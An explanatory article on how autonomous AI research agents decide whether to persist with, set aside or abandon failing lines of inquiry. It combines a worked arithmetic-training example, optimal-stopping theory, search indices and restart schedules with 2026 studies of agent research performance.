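# Deciding when an autonomous research agent should abandon a failing line of inquiry

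## What does it mean for a research agent to abandon a line of inquiry?

A research agent is a language model that plans, runs and interprets experiments over many steps with little human direction. The model itself only produces text, so software around it, called the scaffold, provides tools for writing and running code, a memory, standing instructions and a loop to run in. These agents now spend days on a single question, and many of the ideas they try fail. When an idea isn't working, the agent, a rule in the scaffold or a person monitoring the work has to decide whether to continue, try a different approach or stop altogether. The decision is usually about a line of inquiry, which is one approach to a research question together with the experiments that test and develop it.

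### The research loop

Research agents commonly work in rounds of five steps: propose, implement, run, interpret, and decide. In a hypothetical project, a laboratory trains a small language model on worked arithmetic examples in random order, and the trained model gets 71% of new problems right. The laboratory asks an agent whether a different order would teach the model better, and would count a gain of two percentage points as success. The agent has ten days and 200 GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one of the processors on which such models are trained.

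The agent proposes to put easy problems first, treating problems with fewer digits as easier. It implements the idea as a sorting program and runs a full training, which uses 20 GPU-hours. The score is 71.4%, a gain of 0.4 points. Repeated trainings in random order differ from one another by about a point, so this gain is almost no evidence that the new ordering helps. The agent then tries a gentler ordering, which scores 70.6%, and a steeper one, which scores 71.2%. It has now used 60 GPU-hours and has 140 left. The trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's actions and observations in the run, now contains three results with no clear improvement.

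The decision comes at the end of the round because running an idea often changes how good it looks. *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which experts carried out research ideas from language models and from people. After the experts tried the ideas, review scores fell significantly more for the models' ideas than for the people's, and on many measures the ranking of the two groups flipped.

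Wang and colleagues built a system, BRED, around deciding what to do next. From round to round, BRED keeps the best verified solution so far, called the Champion, and a log with an entry for every round. A language model reads both, along with the remaining budget, a survey of published approaches and a count of recent failures to extend the Champion. It then chooses whether to start a new line from the untouched baseline, extend the Champion with another mechanism, refine what the Champion already has, or stop. The lessons in the log may state only what the agent tried, with which settings, and how it scored. They exclude causal explanations so that later rounds don't rely on one drawn from a single noisy measurement.

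In one run, the controller had ten rounds to improve a time-series forecast with a baseline error of 0.4382. It opened three new lines in three rounds, each modelled on a strong published design, and none beat the baseline. It then reviewed the three failures together, concluded that these designs did not work in this setting, and turned to relationships between the data's channels, which lowered the error to 0.4226. Three extensions lowered it to 0.4172, a round of refinement brought no further improvement, and the controller stopped with two rounds unused.

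Giving the controller the full record seems to have helped. On the same task, the final error was 0.4299 when the controller was given no history and 0.4244 when it was given only the last round. The controller without history also had to restart from the baseline every time, so its higher error may partly reflect the loss of its earlier code. Comparing one round of history with the full history gives better evidence, and that difference was under 2%.

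### Six decisions that go by the name of quitting

In the arithmetic project, "the agent quit" could describe any of the following.

| Decision | What ends | What survives | In the arithmetic project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a run | One execution of an experiment | The hypothesis and the method | The training error explodes after an hour, and the agent kills the run to save the other 19 |
| Dropping a hypothesis | One claim about the world | The question and most of the code | The agent stops believing that digit count captures difficulty |
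| Redesign | The present method, data or hypothesis | The research question | The agent ranks problems by how often a trained model gets them wrong |
| Restarting from scratch | The code, data and results so far | The research question | The agent finds test problems among the training examples and rebuilds everything |
| Abandoning the project | Work on the question itself | The record of the attempt | The agent hands back the 140 GPU-hours |
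| Reporting failure or asking for help | The agent's sole charge of the decision | Everything, until someone answers | The agent describes its three flat results and asks whether a one-point gain would be worth having |

The harm from abandoning something by mistake varies enormously from row to row. Repeating a run that the agent killed too soon takes 20 GPU-hours, whereas nobody may ever return to a question that the agent dropped. The agent also has to judge the evidence separately for each row. An exploding training error is not evidence about whether order matters. Three flat scores are evidence against digit count as a measure of difficulty, but much weaker evidence against ordering in general, because the agent has tried only one way to rank the problems.

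An agent can also quit at one level to avoid quitting at another. If the order of examples makes no difference, an agent that replaces its hypothesis about order every day will look flexible in the log but will still be persisting with a hopeless project. BRED's forecasting run showed the same pattern, dropping three lines in three rounds, but it ended with a good result. So a claim that agents give up too easily, or not easily enough, means little unless it's clear what they are giving up.

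The option designers most easily leave out is asking for help, which is not among BRED's four actions. Yet people already rescue much of agents' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on how the company's own researchers use agents, shows that over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The report does not separate interventions that agents requested from those that researchers made unprompted, and an agent running overnight can count only on help it requests.

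### Two errors, and why curing one can cause the other

Over-persistence means continuing after the evidence shows that stopping or changing course would be better. Premature abandonment means dropping a line of inquiry that was still worth pursuing on the evidence available. Both definitions depend on what the agent could have known at the time. If another laboratory later gets a three-point gain from ordering, this agent may still have been right to stop. Likewise, an agent that succeeds by luck on its tenth attempt may still have been wrong to continue after the first nine.

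An obvious way to curb over-persistence is to limit the number of failures an agent may accept before it moves on, but a stricter limit also makes it abandon more sound lines. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent will open 100 lines, of which 20 are sound and 80 are hopeless. Because of noise, bugs and poor settings, a sound line has only a one-in-three chance of producing a clear improvement in any given round. A hopeless line never produces one. If the agent drops every line that shows no improvement in its first two rounds, it runs 160 rounds on hopeless lines and loses (2/3)², or 44%, of the sound ones, which is about nine. If it waits five rounds, it loses only (2/3)⁵, or 13%, of the sound lines, which is fewer than three, but it runs 400 rounds on hopeless ones.

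Changing the limit only trades lost sound lines against wasted rounds, but better experiments can reduce both. If a sound line gave a positive result in two rounds out of three, the impatient agent would abandon only about two of its 20 sound lines and still waste just 160 rounds, doing better than the patient agent on both counts. Much of what looks like too much or too little patience in an agent may therefore be the result of weak tests.

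BRED's code has limits against both persisting too long and stopping too soon. After three extensions in a row without progress, the code turns a further extension into a new line. It also refuses a stop if the Champion has improved in either of the last two rounds. Both limits lapse in the last 30% of rounds, when the controller may only refine or stop. In the forecasting run, the Champion had improved in round seven, so the code would have refused the stop at round nine if it had come before the last 30% of rounds. Restricting the controller this way carries its own risk, because it cannot start a new line in round eight of ten, even a promising one. Wang and colleagues varied what the controller could read but not the limits, so their comparison cannot show whether the limits help.

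An agent may abandon one goal too early and persist with one approach too long in the same project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the research questions of unpublished papers. Both agents dropped their most ambitious targets within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that.

### What the decision depends on

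The agent with three flat results has 140 GPU-hours left. Its best remaining idea about order is to rank problems by how often a trained model gets them wrong. A proper test would take 80 GPU-hours, and the agent estimates a 20% chance of success. If a two-point gain would save the laboratory 600 GPU-hours of later training, the expected saving is 0.2 × 600 = 120 GPU-hours. After subtracting the 80 for the test, continuing would save 40 GPU-hours on average. The 60 already used do not enter the calculation because the agent cannot recover them.

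On those figures the agent should continue, provided it has nothing better to do. But suppose it could instead remove wrong answers from the training examples, which would take 40 GPU-hours and have a 30% chance of the same gain. The expected net value of doing so is 0.3 × 600 − 40 = 140. If the agent has 140 GPU-hours left, it has enough for both, so it should clean the data first and return to the ordering idea only if cleaning fails. If it has 100 left, it has enough for only one and should abandon the ordering idea, even though nothing about that idea has changed.

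The decision in this example depends on the chance of success, the value of success, the compute still needed, the remaining budget and the alternatives. An agent can look up its budget and estimate the compute fairly well. The value of success depends on what the laboratory wants, which is one reason for the agent to ask. The chance of success is the hardest to estimate. The ordering idea is worth continuing only if that chance is above 80/600, or about 13%. An agent that estimates 20% should therefore continue and one that estimates 10% should stop, but three noisy results with a different ranking method are hardly enough to show which estimate is closer. The calculation also assumes that the agent commits all 80 GPU-hours at once, when in practice it could use ten, look at the result and reconsider. The formal theory of stopping rules, which specify whether to continue given what the agent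 has seen so far, covers that case.

### How often attempts fail

Some of the work that agents now do has a low chance of success. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of results by an internal model on open problems in mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. So roughly 9% of the problems yielded a result and 6% a full solution. These rates are approximate because 372 is the number of groups into which OpenAI sorted its papers, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). They also depend heavily on the choice of problems. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement.

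At this success rate, failed attempts may account for most of the compute. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro compute, but it gives no average for the attempts that produced nothing. If those also took three hours each, the total compute per result, including failures, was about 32 hours. If the model could have recognised every hopeless attempt after one hour, without losing a single success, the total would have dropped to about 13 hours. Under these assumptions, that saving is an upper bound, because a real one-hour cut-off would also have ended some of the attempts that produced proofs.

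Nobody outside OpenAI can say how well the model managed this. Leech and colleagues report that the company published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the proofs, so readers cannot tell whether a typical failed attempt ended because the model gave up, ran out of budget, or produced a proof that did not hold. Human judgment probably played little part while the model worked, because almost all the results came from a single agent with a single prompt, according to OpenAI's account in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

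Agents do better on ordinary research tasks. In November, OpenAI followed its September report with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which covers work that its researchers hand to agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The kind of task mattered even more than its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided in an estimated 79% of cases when they monitored training runs for problems, but in only 25% when they wrote code for running and serving models.

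OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March is not a pure measure of ability. The remaining 54% of the shorter tasks were not all dead ends. Agents finished some of them after a person stepped in, and many of the tasks are engineering jobs with a known solution, where the right response to failure is usually to fix the bug. An agent that brings habits from such work to open research, where the idea itself may be wrong, may persist too long.

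For now, people make most of the larger decisions. The classification of AI research used in OpenAI's September report begins with a "Decide" phase, which covers what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text OpenAI's agents produced, and the company says people still judge which ideas and results to pursue. But by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. At that ratio, researchers cannot follow every trajectory in real time, and agents increasingly make the smaller decisions, such as whether to give a failing method one more run.

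## When should a rational researcher stop?

Deciding whether to give a failing method one more run is a problem in optimal stopping, the branch of mathematics about when to end a process that uses resources as it continues. In the simplest version for research, there is a single line of inquiry that is either good or hopeless. Each experiment succeeds with probability q if the line is good and always fails if it is hopeless. An experiment uses resources worth c, and a success is worth R and ends the project. The researcher initially believes the line is good with probability p.

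### One line that is either good or hopeless

The next experiment succeeds only if the line is good and the experiment also works. The probability of both is pq, so the expected payoff is pqR. The experiment is worth running while pqR is at least c, so the researcher should stop once p falls below c/(qR).

Each failure lowers p, because hopeless lines fail more often than good ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the new value:

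p after a failure = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

The formula assumes that the experiment was a fair test. A bug that would have sunk any idea should leave p where it was.

Suppose the line has an even chance of being good (p = 0.5), each experiment on a good line has a one-in-five chance of success (q = 0.2), and a success is worth 20 times the resources an experiment uses. The threshold for p is then 1/(0.2 × 20) = 0.25.

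| Failures so far | Probability that the line is good | Expected payoff of the next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.444 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 0.390 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.339 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 0.291 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 0.247 | 0.99 |

After five failures, the probability is just under the threshold, and the researcher quits. At the start, this plan has a 34% chance of success and an expected profit of 2.54. A sixth experiment would lose only about 0.01 on average, so stopping one experiment too late hardly matters, but planning for up to ten would reduce the expected profit by a third.

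A researcher who follows the rule perfectly will still drop about one good line in three, because a good line has a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance of failing five times in a row. Dropping these lines is not premature, because on the evidence available another experiment was not worth running.

The rule looks only one experiment ahead. That is enough here, though it would be a mistake in many problems where an experiment that loses money by itself can open the way to a profitable one. In this problem a success ends the project, so the researcher reaches a second experiment only after a failure, when p is lower than before. If the next experiment isn't worth its cost, every later one is worth even less. Vu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization*, prove a more general version of this result for searches that train many candidate models a little at a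 time. They show that one-step lookahead stops at exactly the right point if no further step could make continuing look worthwhile again.

### The price of a limited budget

The cost c may leave out what else the researcher could do with the same resources. In the arithmetic project, those alternatives were enough to rule out the ordering idea when only 100 GPU-hours remained. The researcher can account for them by adding to each experiment's cost the value the resources would produce in their best other use.

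In the example, a price of 1 raises the full cost of an experiment to 2 and the threshold to 0.5. The line starts at that threshold, so the first experiment just breaks even. After one failure the probability falls to 0.444 and the researcher should quit, four experiments sooner than before. A line that started with a probability below 0.5 would not be worth opening.

Suppose the researcher has a large supply of untested lines just like this one, and every success pays separately. The first experiment on a fresh line has an expected payoff of 2 and costs 1, for a net gain of 1. That gain is the opportunity cost of running another experiment on an old line. A second experiment on a line that has already failed once has a net gain of only 0.78, so the researcher should move on, even though the old line is still profitable. Moving on is less attractive when a new line takes some preparation,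 as it usually does. If the preparation also costs 1, the best policy is to give each line up to three experiments, which brings in about 0.43 per experiment after all costs.

Usually nobody tells an agent how much improvement would justify using each unit of its budget. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, derive this threshold from the size of the budget. Bayesian optimisation searches for good settings, such as those for training a model, by using a statistical model of the results so far to choose what to test next. Let U be the expected improvement from replacing the first setting with the best one that exists, and let B − C be the budget that remains after the first test. Requiring an expected gain of at least U/(B − C) per unit of budget keeps expected use within the budget. If the best setting would be 10 points better on average and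 100 GPU-hours remain, the threshold is 0.1 points per hour, so a 20-hour test must have an expected gain of at least 2 points. This threshold can be too cautious and leave budget unused, so Xie and colleagues also test a variant that halves it whenever the search would otherwise stop.

The same approach works for tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. *STARE* (2026) describes a learned stopping policy for agents that answer questions about long videos. The policy's objective combines errors with token use, and a single number sets how much tokens count relative to errors. Raising that number makes the agent stop sooner and accept more mistakes.

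Funding stops earlier when the funder cannot control how the researcher uses the money, much as it does when the budget price is high. *The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2001) applies the good-or-hopeless model to projects funded by an outside investor. The person running the project could divert the money to private use, so the expected return has to cover both the investor's cost and the reward that makes honest use of the money worthwhile. This doubles the threshold. In the example, funding would end at a probability of 0.5, although continuing to 0.25 would be efficient. Bergemann and Hege find that funding stops too early whether or not the investor can observe how the money is used.

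### Why past spending drops out

None of these calculations includes what the researcher has already spent, just as the calculation for the arithmetic project excluded the 60 GPU-hours already used. That spending is the same whether the researcher stops or continues, so it cancels out of the comparison. Economists call money, time or effort that no decision can recover a sunk cost. Earlier work should influence the decision only through its effect on the probability of success, the best result in hand and the amount of work still to do.

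That last effect can make a bad project worth finishing. A researcher might start a project with ten stages that cost 1 each, expecting it to pay 15, and learn after six stages that it will pay only 8. The project was not worth starting, because its total cost is 10. But the remaining four stages cost only 4, so finishing reduces the researcher's overall loss from 6 to 2.

Suppose another researcher has also spent 6 on this project but discovers a data error that forces a complete rebuild. Ten stages now remain for a payoff of 8, so this researcher should quit. Both researchers have spent the same amount and differ only in the cost still to come. In the good-or-hopeless model, failed experiments never reduce that cost. After five failures, a sixth experiment still costs 1 and is less likely to succeed than the first was. "We have come this far" is therefore a good argument for continuing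 when the work accumulates towards a known end, but not when each attempt starts from the same place.

### The option value of good news

In the basic model, the researcher becomes steadily more pessimistic until a success ends the project. Many real experiments can also produce encouraging results that don't end the project, and a researcher who looks only one step ahead undervalues those experiments.

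Suppose the probability that the line is good has fallen to 0.2 in the example. Another attempt has an expected payoff of 0.8 and costs 1, so under the rule the researcher should stop. But the researcher may also be able to run a diagnostic experiment that costs 1, has no payoff of its own, and reveals for certain whether the line is good. With probability 0.2 it shows that the line is good, and the researcher can then repeat the original experiment until it succeeds. That takes five attempts on average, so the expected cost is 5 and the payoff is 20, a gain of 15. If the line is bad, the researcher quits and loses nothing more. The diagnostic is therefore worth 0.2 × 15 − 1 = 2, and the researcher should run it.

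The diagnostic has an immediate value of −1 and an option value of 3, which comes from being free to continue after a good result and quit after a bad one. Vu and colleagues divide the value of any step into these two parts, an immediate net gain and an option value. Stopping is premature exactly when some available step has an option value larger than its immediate loss.

How much this matters depends on the cost of a step. Vu and colleagues calculated that one-step lookahead stops too early on average when steps are cheap, but loses little when they are expensive. They also built a correction that looks two steps ahead before accepting a stop, and tested it on recorded training runs from three collections. The correction helped on two of the three when costs were low, but one-step lookahead did about as well in most settings when costs were high. An agent deciding whether to run a five-minute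 check should therefore consider what the result could lead to, while the immediate gain may be a good enough guide for an expensive training run.

Option value also arises when the first success shows that a method will keep producing returns. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Cripps, Keller and Rady, 2003) compares a safe method, whose return is known, with a risky one that returns a lot if it is good and nothing if it is bad. Suppose the safe method returns 1 a year and a good risky method returns an average of 4 a year. The good risky method's returns come in lumps, at random, about once every five years, and the first lump proves that the method is good.

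A researcher who compares only this year's returns will switch to the safe method when 4p falls below 1, at p = 0.25. But a breakthrough would also reveal a method that is better by 3 a year forever, which is worth 30 at an interest rate of 10%. The chance of a first breakthrough within a year is roughly 0.2 × p, so this adds 6p to the value of trying. The researcher should therefore continue until 4p + 6p falls below 1, at p = 0.1. Starting from even odds, p takes about five and a half years without a breakthrough to fall to 0.25 and eleven years to fall to 0.1, so counting the later benefits doubles how long the researcher should keep trying.

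This argument justifies more patience only if the payoff R excludes the later benefits that a success would make possible. Otherwise, adding option value counts those benefits twice. Anyone can also say of a failing project that the next result might change everything. Such a claim needs a particular result, its probability, and a profitable course of action that the researcher would take only after seeing that result, as in the diagnostic example.

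When several researchers can see each other's results, each has a reason to stop early and let the others run the experiments. If two researchers in the example above pooled their returns, they should continue until p falls to about 0.06, because a breakthrough would help both. Cripps and colleagues show that when each researcher cares only about their own return and all behave alike, they stop at the same point as a researcher working alone, which is 0.1 in this example. A laboratory could create the same problem by scoring each agent only on its own results.

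### Choosing between several lines

When several lines of inquiry are open, quitting one usually means switching to another, and the researcher may return to the first later. The number of possible plans grows so quickly that comparing them all soon becomes impossible. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) repeats an old story about an eminent researcher who, when told that someone had solved this planning problem, replied that it was "not of such a nature that it can be solved".

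John Gittins reduced the problem of choosing between lines of inquiry to calculating one number for each line. Suppose a researcher can either give up a line now for a guaranteed reward, or work on it for at least one more step and still be able to take the reward afterwards. The Gittins index is the reward at which the two choices are equally good. The researcher should take the reward now if it is higher than the index, and work on the line if it is lower. The index depends only on the line itself, and the best policy is always to work on the line with the highest index.

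Scully and Terenin give the conditions under which this policy is optimal. The researcher works on one line at a time, and a line does not change while nobody is working on it. Results on one line reveal nothing about another. The researcher knows the probabilities of all possible results and wants the highest expected total reward. The researcher chooses which line to work on, but each line can be advanced in only one way.

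Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a version that is easy to calculate by hand. Each line takes a single step, which costs c and reveals a payoff X. The researcher can try as many lines as they like but in the end uses only the best result, as when a company develops several ways to make the same product. Every line has a reservation value z, which satisfies

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

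The right-hand side is the expected improvement for someone who already holds a result worth z, since a new result adds only the amount by which it exceeds z. So z is the value of the current result at which trying the line would just break even. The researcher tries lines from the highest z to the lowest and stops once their best result exceeds every remaining z. For a line that yields a result worth R with probability p and nothing otherwise, z = R − c/p.

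Suppose two lines of inquiry each cost 1 to try. One yields 10 with probability 0.2 and the other yields 4 with probability 0.5. Both have an expected net gain of 1, but their reservation values are 10 − 1/0.2 = 5 and 4 − 1/0.5 = 2, so the researcher should try the riskier line first. If it succeeds, the researcher has 10 and no reason to try the other. A researcher who starts with the safer line will try both whatever happens, because even a result of 4 is below the riskier line's reservation value of 5. Starting with the riskier line saves the cost of the second experiment one time in five, which raises the expected net gain from 1.6 to 1.8.

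The riskier line can be worth trying first even when it looks worse by every ordinary measure. Weitzman describes two technologies that could replace the same production process. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and will save either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. But if a company has time to develop both, starting with omega has an expected value of 56.3, against 55.9 for starting with alpha. A company that could develop only one should choose alpha, so a tight deadline favours the safer line.

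With independent lines of this kind, a researcher who looks only one step ahead will stop at the right time but may choose the wrong line to try next. In an example by Scully and Terenin, the researcher already holds a result worth 10 and can try for a half chance of 14 or a one-in-five chance of 18, giving up 1 for each attempt. The 14 has a larger immediate expected gain, 1 against 0.6, but a lower reservation value, 12 against 13. Trying the 18 first is slightly better, with a final expected value of 11.4 instead of 11.3. In other cases, the loss from choosing by immediate gain can be arbitrarily large.

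Weitzman noted that his rule left out research that one pays for in stages, with the option of backing out. *The Staged Pandora's Box* (Vu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for lines of inquiry that advance in stages and that the researcher can pause and resume. The lines must still be independent, and the researcher still advances the one with the highest index until the best usable result is at least as good as every index.

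If the researcher needs only one success, the index of the good-or-hopeless line is 20 − 1/(pq). It starts at 10 and falls to 8.75 after one failure, 7.2 after two and 5.2 after three. If another line has an index of 8, the researcher should leave the first line after its second failure and return to it if the other one fails. With two identical copies of the line, the best policy is to alternate between them. So the researcher should often respond to a failure by setting the line aside for a while, and an agent that deletes its code and notes when it leaves a line loses the option to return.

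### When the odds are unknown

Successive halving requires only a ranking of the candidates, whereas Gittins's index and Weitzman's rule require a probability for every outcome. People use it mainly to choose settings for training a model. They give every candidate a small amount of compute, drop the worse half, double the allowance for the rest, and repeat. With 16 candidates and 64 GPU-hours, every candidate would get one hour, the best eight would get two more hours each, the best four would get another four each, and the last two would get another eight each. The winner would receive 15 hours in total, compared with four under an equal split.

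Successive halving works well if early scores predict later ones. Otherwise, the first round may eliminate a candidate that learns slowly but would have ended up best. Hyperband, an extension of the method, reduces this risk by running it several times, sometimes with many candidates and a short first round, and sometimes with fewer candidates and a longer one.

Successive halving doesn't test whether the search as a whole is worth continuing. It follows a schedule set in advance and will still pick a winner from 16 hopeless candidates. An agent can use it to decide which lines to drop, but needs another criterion, such as a minimum score, to decide whether to drop the whole question.

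Restarting is useful when the same search can take very different amounts of time. A Las Vegas algorithm, for example, always gives a correct answer, but its running time depends on chance. Suppose half of its runs take ten minutes and the other half take 1,000 minutes because an unlucky early choice sent the search in a bad direction. The average running time is 505 minutes. If the researcher restarts the search with new random choices whenever ten minutes pass without an answer, it will need two attempts on average, or 20 minutes. Statisticians call running times heavy-tailed when very long runs are common enough to raise the average in this way.

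To choose ten minutes as the cut-off, the researcher has to know how running times vary. In 1993 Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman published a schedule that works without this knowledge. It uses runs of length 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so most runs are short, with an occasional long one in case the problem needs it. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025), which applies the idea to robots' movements, states that if the best schedule for a given program takes time T on average, theirs takes at most a constant multiple of T log T, and that no schedule can achieve a better rate for every program. Someone with many similar problems may be able to improve on this. *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances* (Streeter, Golovin and Smith, 2007) presents algorithms for choosing one schedule for a whole set.

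Restarting makes sense only if an attempt becomes less likely to finish soon the longer it runs. If the chance of finishing in the next minute never changes, a restart gains nothing, and if progress accumulates, as in the ten-stage project, a restart throws it away. The new attempt also has to differ from the old one, because a language model that begins again with the same instructions may well repeat its mistake.

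In research, there may also be no answer to find. If the researcher is unsure whether the ten-minute search can succeed at all, each restart becomes an experiment in the good-or-hopeless model with q = 0.5. Starting from even odds, four failed attempts reduce the probability that a ten-minute answer exists to about 6%, so by then the failures are evidence against the approach as well as the individual runs.

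### Where open-ended research breaks the assumptions

Language models can do some of this reasoning when the problem is clearly specified. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) describes a game in which one of several boxes contains a prize. A model can guess which box it is or first check a box, which shrinks the eventual reward by a fixed factor. If each check leaves 90% of the reward, the model should guess once it is more than 90% sure of a box. Even small models could weigh uncertainty against lost reward in this game, but models had trouble reasoning about such tradeoffs in two more realistic tasks. Open-ended research is harder still, because the agent isn't given a list of possible answers or their probabilities.

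The stopping point is sensitive to those probabilities. The next table varies only the researcher's starting estimates, with the cost fixed at 1 and the payoff at 20.

| Probability that the line is good | Chance of success per experiment if it is | Failures before quitting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 |

A researcher could defend a starting estimate of either 0.3 or 0.7 for a new idea, but should quit after two failures in the first case and nine in the second. The researcher should persist longest when q is moderate. When q is low, even a good line rarely succeeds, so each experiment is a poor bet and the researcher should quit almost at once. When q is high, each failure is stronger evidence against the line, so the researcher should quit a little sooner than in the moderate case. Past success rates can help set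 the starting estimate, but only if the earlier problems were similar, as OpenAI's widely differing rates in mathematics showed.

A researcher can also learn the odds during the search. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, proved that for a large class of learning rules, reservation prices still determine both what to try next and when to stop. The searcher must still start with a description of the possible payoffs and a rule for revising it. The statistical model can also be unstable early on, so in their experiments Xie and colleagues did not let any rule stop the search during the first 20 evaluations. An agent limited to five training runs cannot take this precaution. It might instead use a value estimate learned from earlier projects, if those projects were similar enough.

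Lines of inquiry are also rarely independent. Suppose two lines depend on the same premise, which has a 20% chance of being true, and the researcher will use only the better result. The first line costs 1 and pays 4 if the premise is true, while the second costs 3 and pays 10. Each loses money on average by itself, so a researcher who applied Weitzman's rule to them separately would try neither. But the researcher can use the first line to test the premise and try the second only if the first succeeds, for an expected profit of 0.2 × (10 − 3) − 1 = 0.4.

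When several variants of an idea share a premise, each failure should lower the researcher's confidence in the next variant, which can also make it right to stop sooner. An agent that gives every new variant a 50% chance of success, regardless of earlier failures, will keep going long after it should have dropped the premise.

When lines of inquiry are related, no rule that scores each line by itself can always be right. Vu and colleagues show this in *The Staged Pandora's Box* with pairs of problems in which every line, considered separately, looks the same in both problems, but the best first step is different. They also show that recalculating the indices after every result comes close to the best policy if results on one line barely change the value of the others. That condition often fails in research, where an experiment may be intended to shed light on a whole family of ideas.

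Recalculation can still work reasonably well in practice. Xie and colleagues' rule revises its predictions for every candidate after each test and stops when no candidate's expected improvement is worth the computing time needed to test it. They prove that, if the statistical model is right, the rule does no worse on average than stopping after the first test. They compared seven stopping rules on recorded results for tuning models on 35 datasets. Their rule ranked in the top three on 21 to 28 of the datasets, depending on how heavily computing time was weighted and how the search chose its next test. In a separate test on three image datasets, crude rules, including one that stops after five tests without an improvement, did better on two. All of these searches had a fixed list of candidates, and the researchers knew what a good score was.

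A research agent has no complete list of candidate ideas, because it can always think of a new one. How long it should stay with a failing idea depends on what else it could do with its budget. In the original example, a researcher with no other use for the resources should stay for five failures, while one with an endless supply of equally good ideas should leave after the first. An agent in the middle of a project usually doesn't know which of these cases is closer to its own.

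The agent could treat the search for new ideas as another line of inquiry, with its own resource needs and chance of success. Suppose a session of reading and brainstorming uses the same resources as one experiment. A fresh line like the one in the example is worth 2.54, so the session is worthwhile if it produces such a line half the time, but not if it does so a quarter of the time. The agent has to guess that rate, and should lower its estimate after sessions that produce nothing, just as it lowers p after failed experiments.

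## Did the idea fail, or only the test?

Under the good-or-hopeless model, every failed experiment counts as a fair test, but an experiment can fail even when the idea is right. The code may contain a bug, which the agent should fix before rerunning the experiment. The experiment may be too small to detect the gain and need repeating on a larger scale. The settings may suit the old method better than the new one, in which case the agent has to redesign the comparison. All three problems can produce the same flat score as a false idea, but only a false idea should be abandoned.

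### How much one failure should count

Suppose an idea has an even chance of being good. A good idea passes the test 80% of the time and a bad one never does. After one failure, the probability that the idea is good is

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 0.17

Now suppose that half of all implementations are broken and that a broken one always fails. A good idea then passes only 40% of the time, and the same failure gives

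0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.38

| Failures | Code known to work | New code each time, half of it broken | Same unchecked code each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

The agent needs about three independent failures of unchecked code to learn as much as it would from one failure of working code. Rerunning the same code can't replace independent attempts, because a bug would make it fail every time, so the probability never drops below a third. New code by the same model is probably more informative than a rerun but less informative than an independent attempt, because the model may repeat its mistake.

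Checking the code usually takes less work than rewriting it twice. After the first failure, there is a 62.5% chance that the implementation was broken. The probability that the idea is right returns to 50% if a check finds the bug, and drops to 17% if the check shows that the code worked.

### Bugs that look like bad ideas

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, reports that agents made this mistake in a version of the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as few steps as possible. Across 153 runs by 18 models, agents could change only the optimizer (the rule for updating the model's weights) and related settings. Almost every model found the same winning ideas, but the weaker ones treated their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5, for example, discarded row normalisation twice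 because of its own scaling bugs.

Row normalisation rescales the rows of a weight update to a common size, so a wrong scale factor alone can spoil it. The idea was probably sound. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), which describes earlier runs by two other agents, reports a modest gain from one version of it. The August report mentions Grok's mistake in one sentence and doesn't estimate its effect on the step count. Grok's best run needed 3,120 steps, compared with 3,290 for the starting recipe and 2,600 for the human record.

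*The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research, describes a similar case that ended better. An agent's code ran out of memory, and the agent concluded that its method "doesn't scale". Further investigation showed that the code was building a large matrix it didn't need. Once that was fixed, the method ran and clearly beat the baseline.

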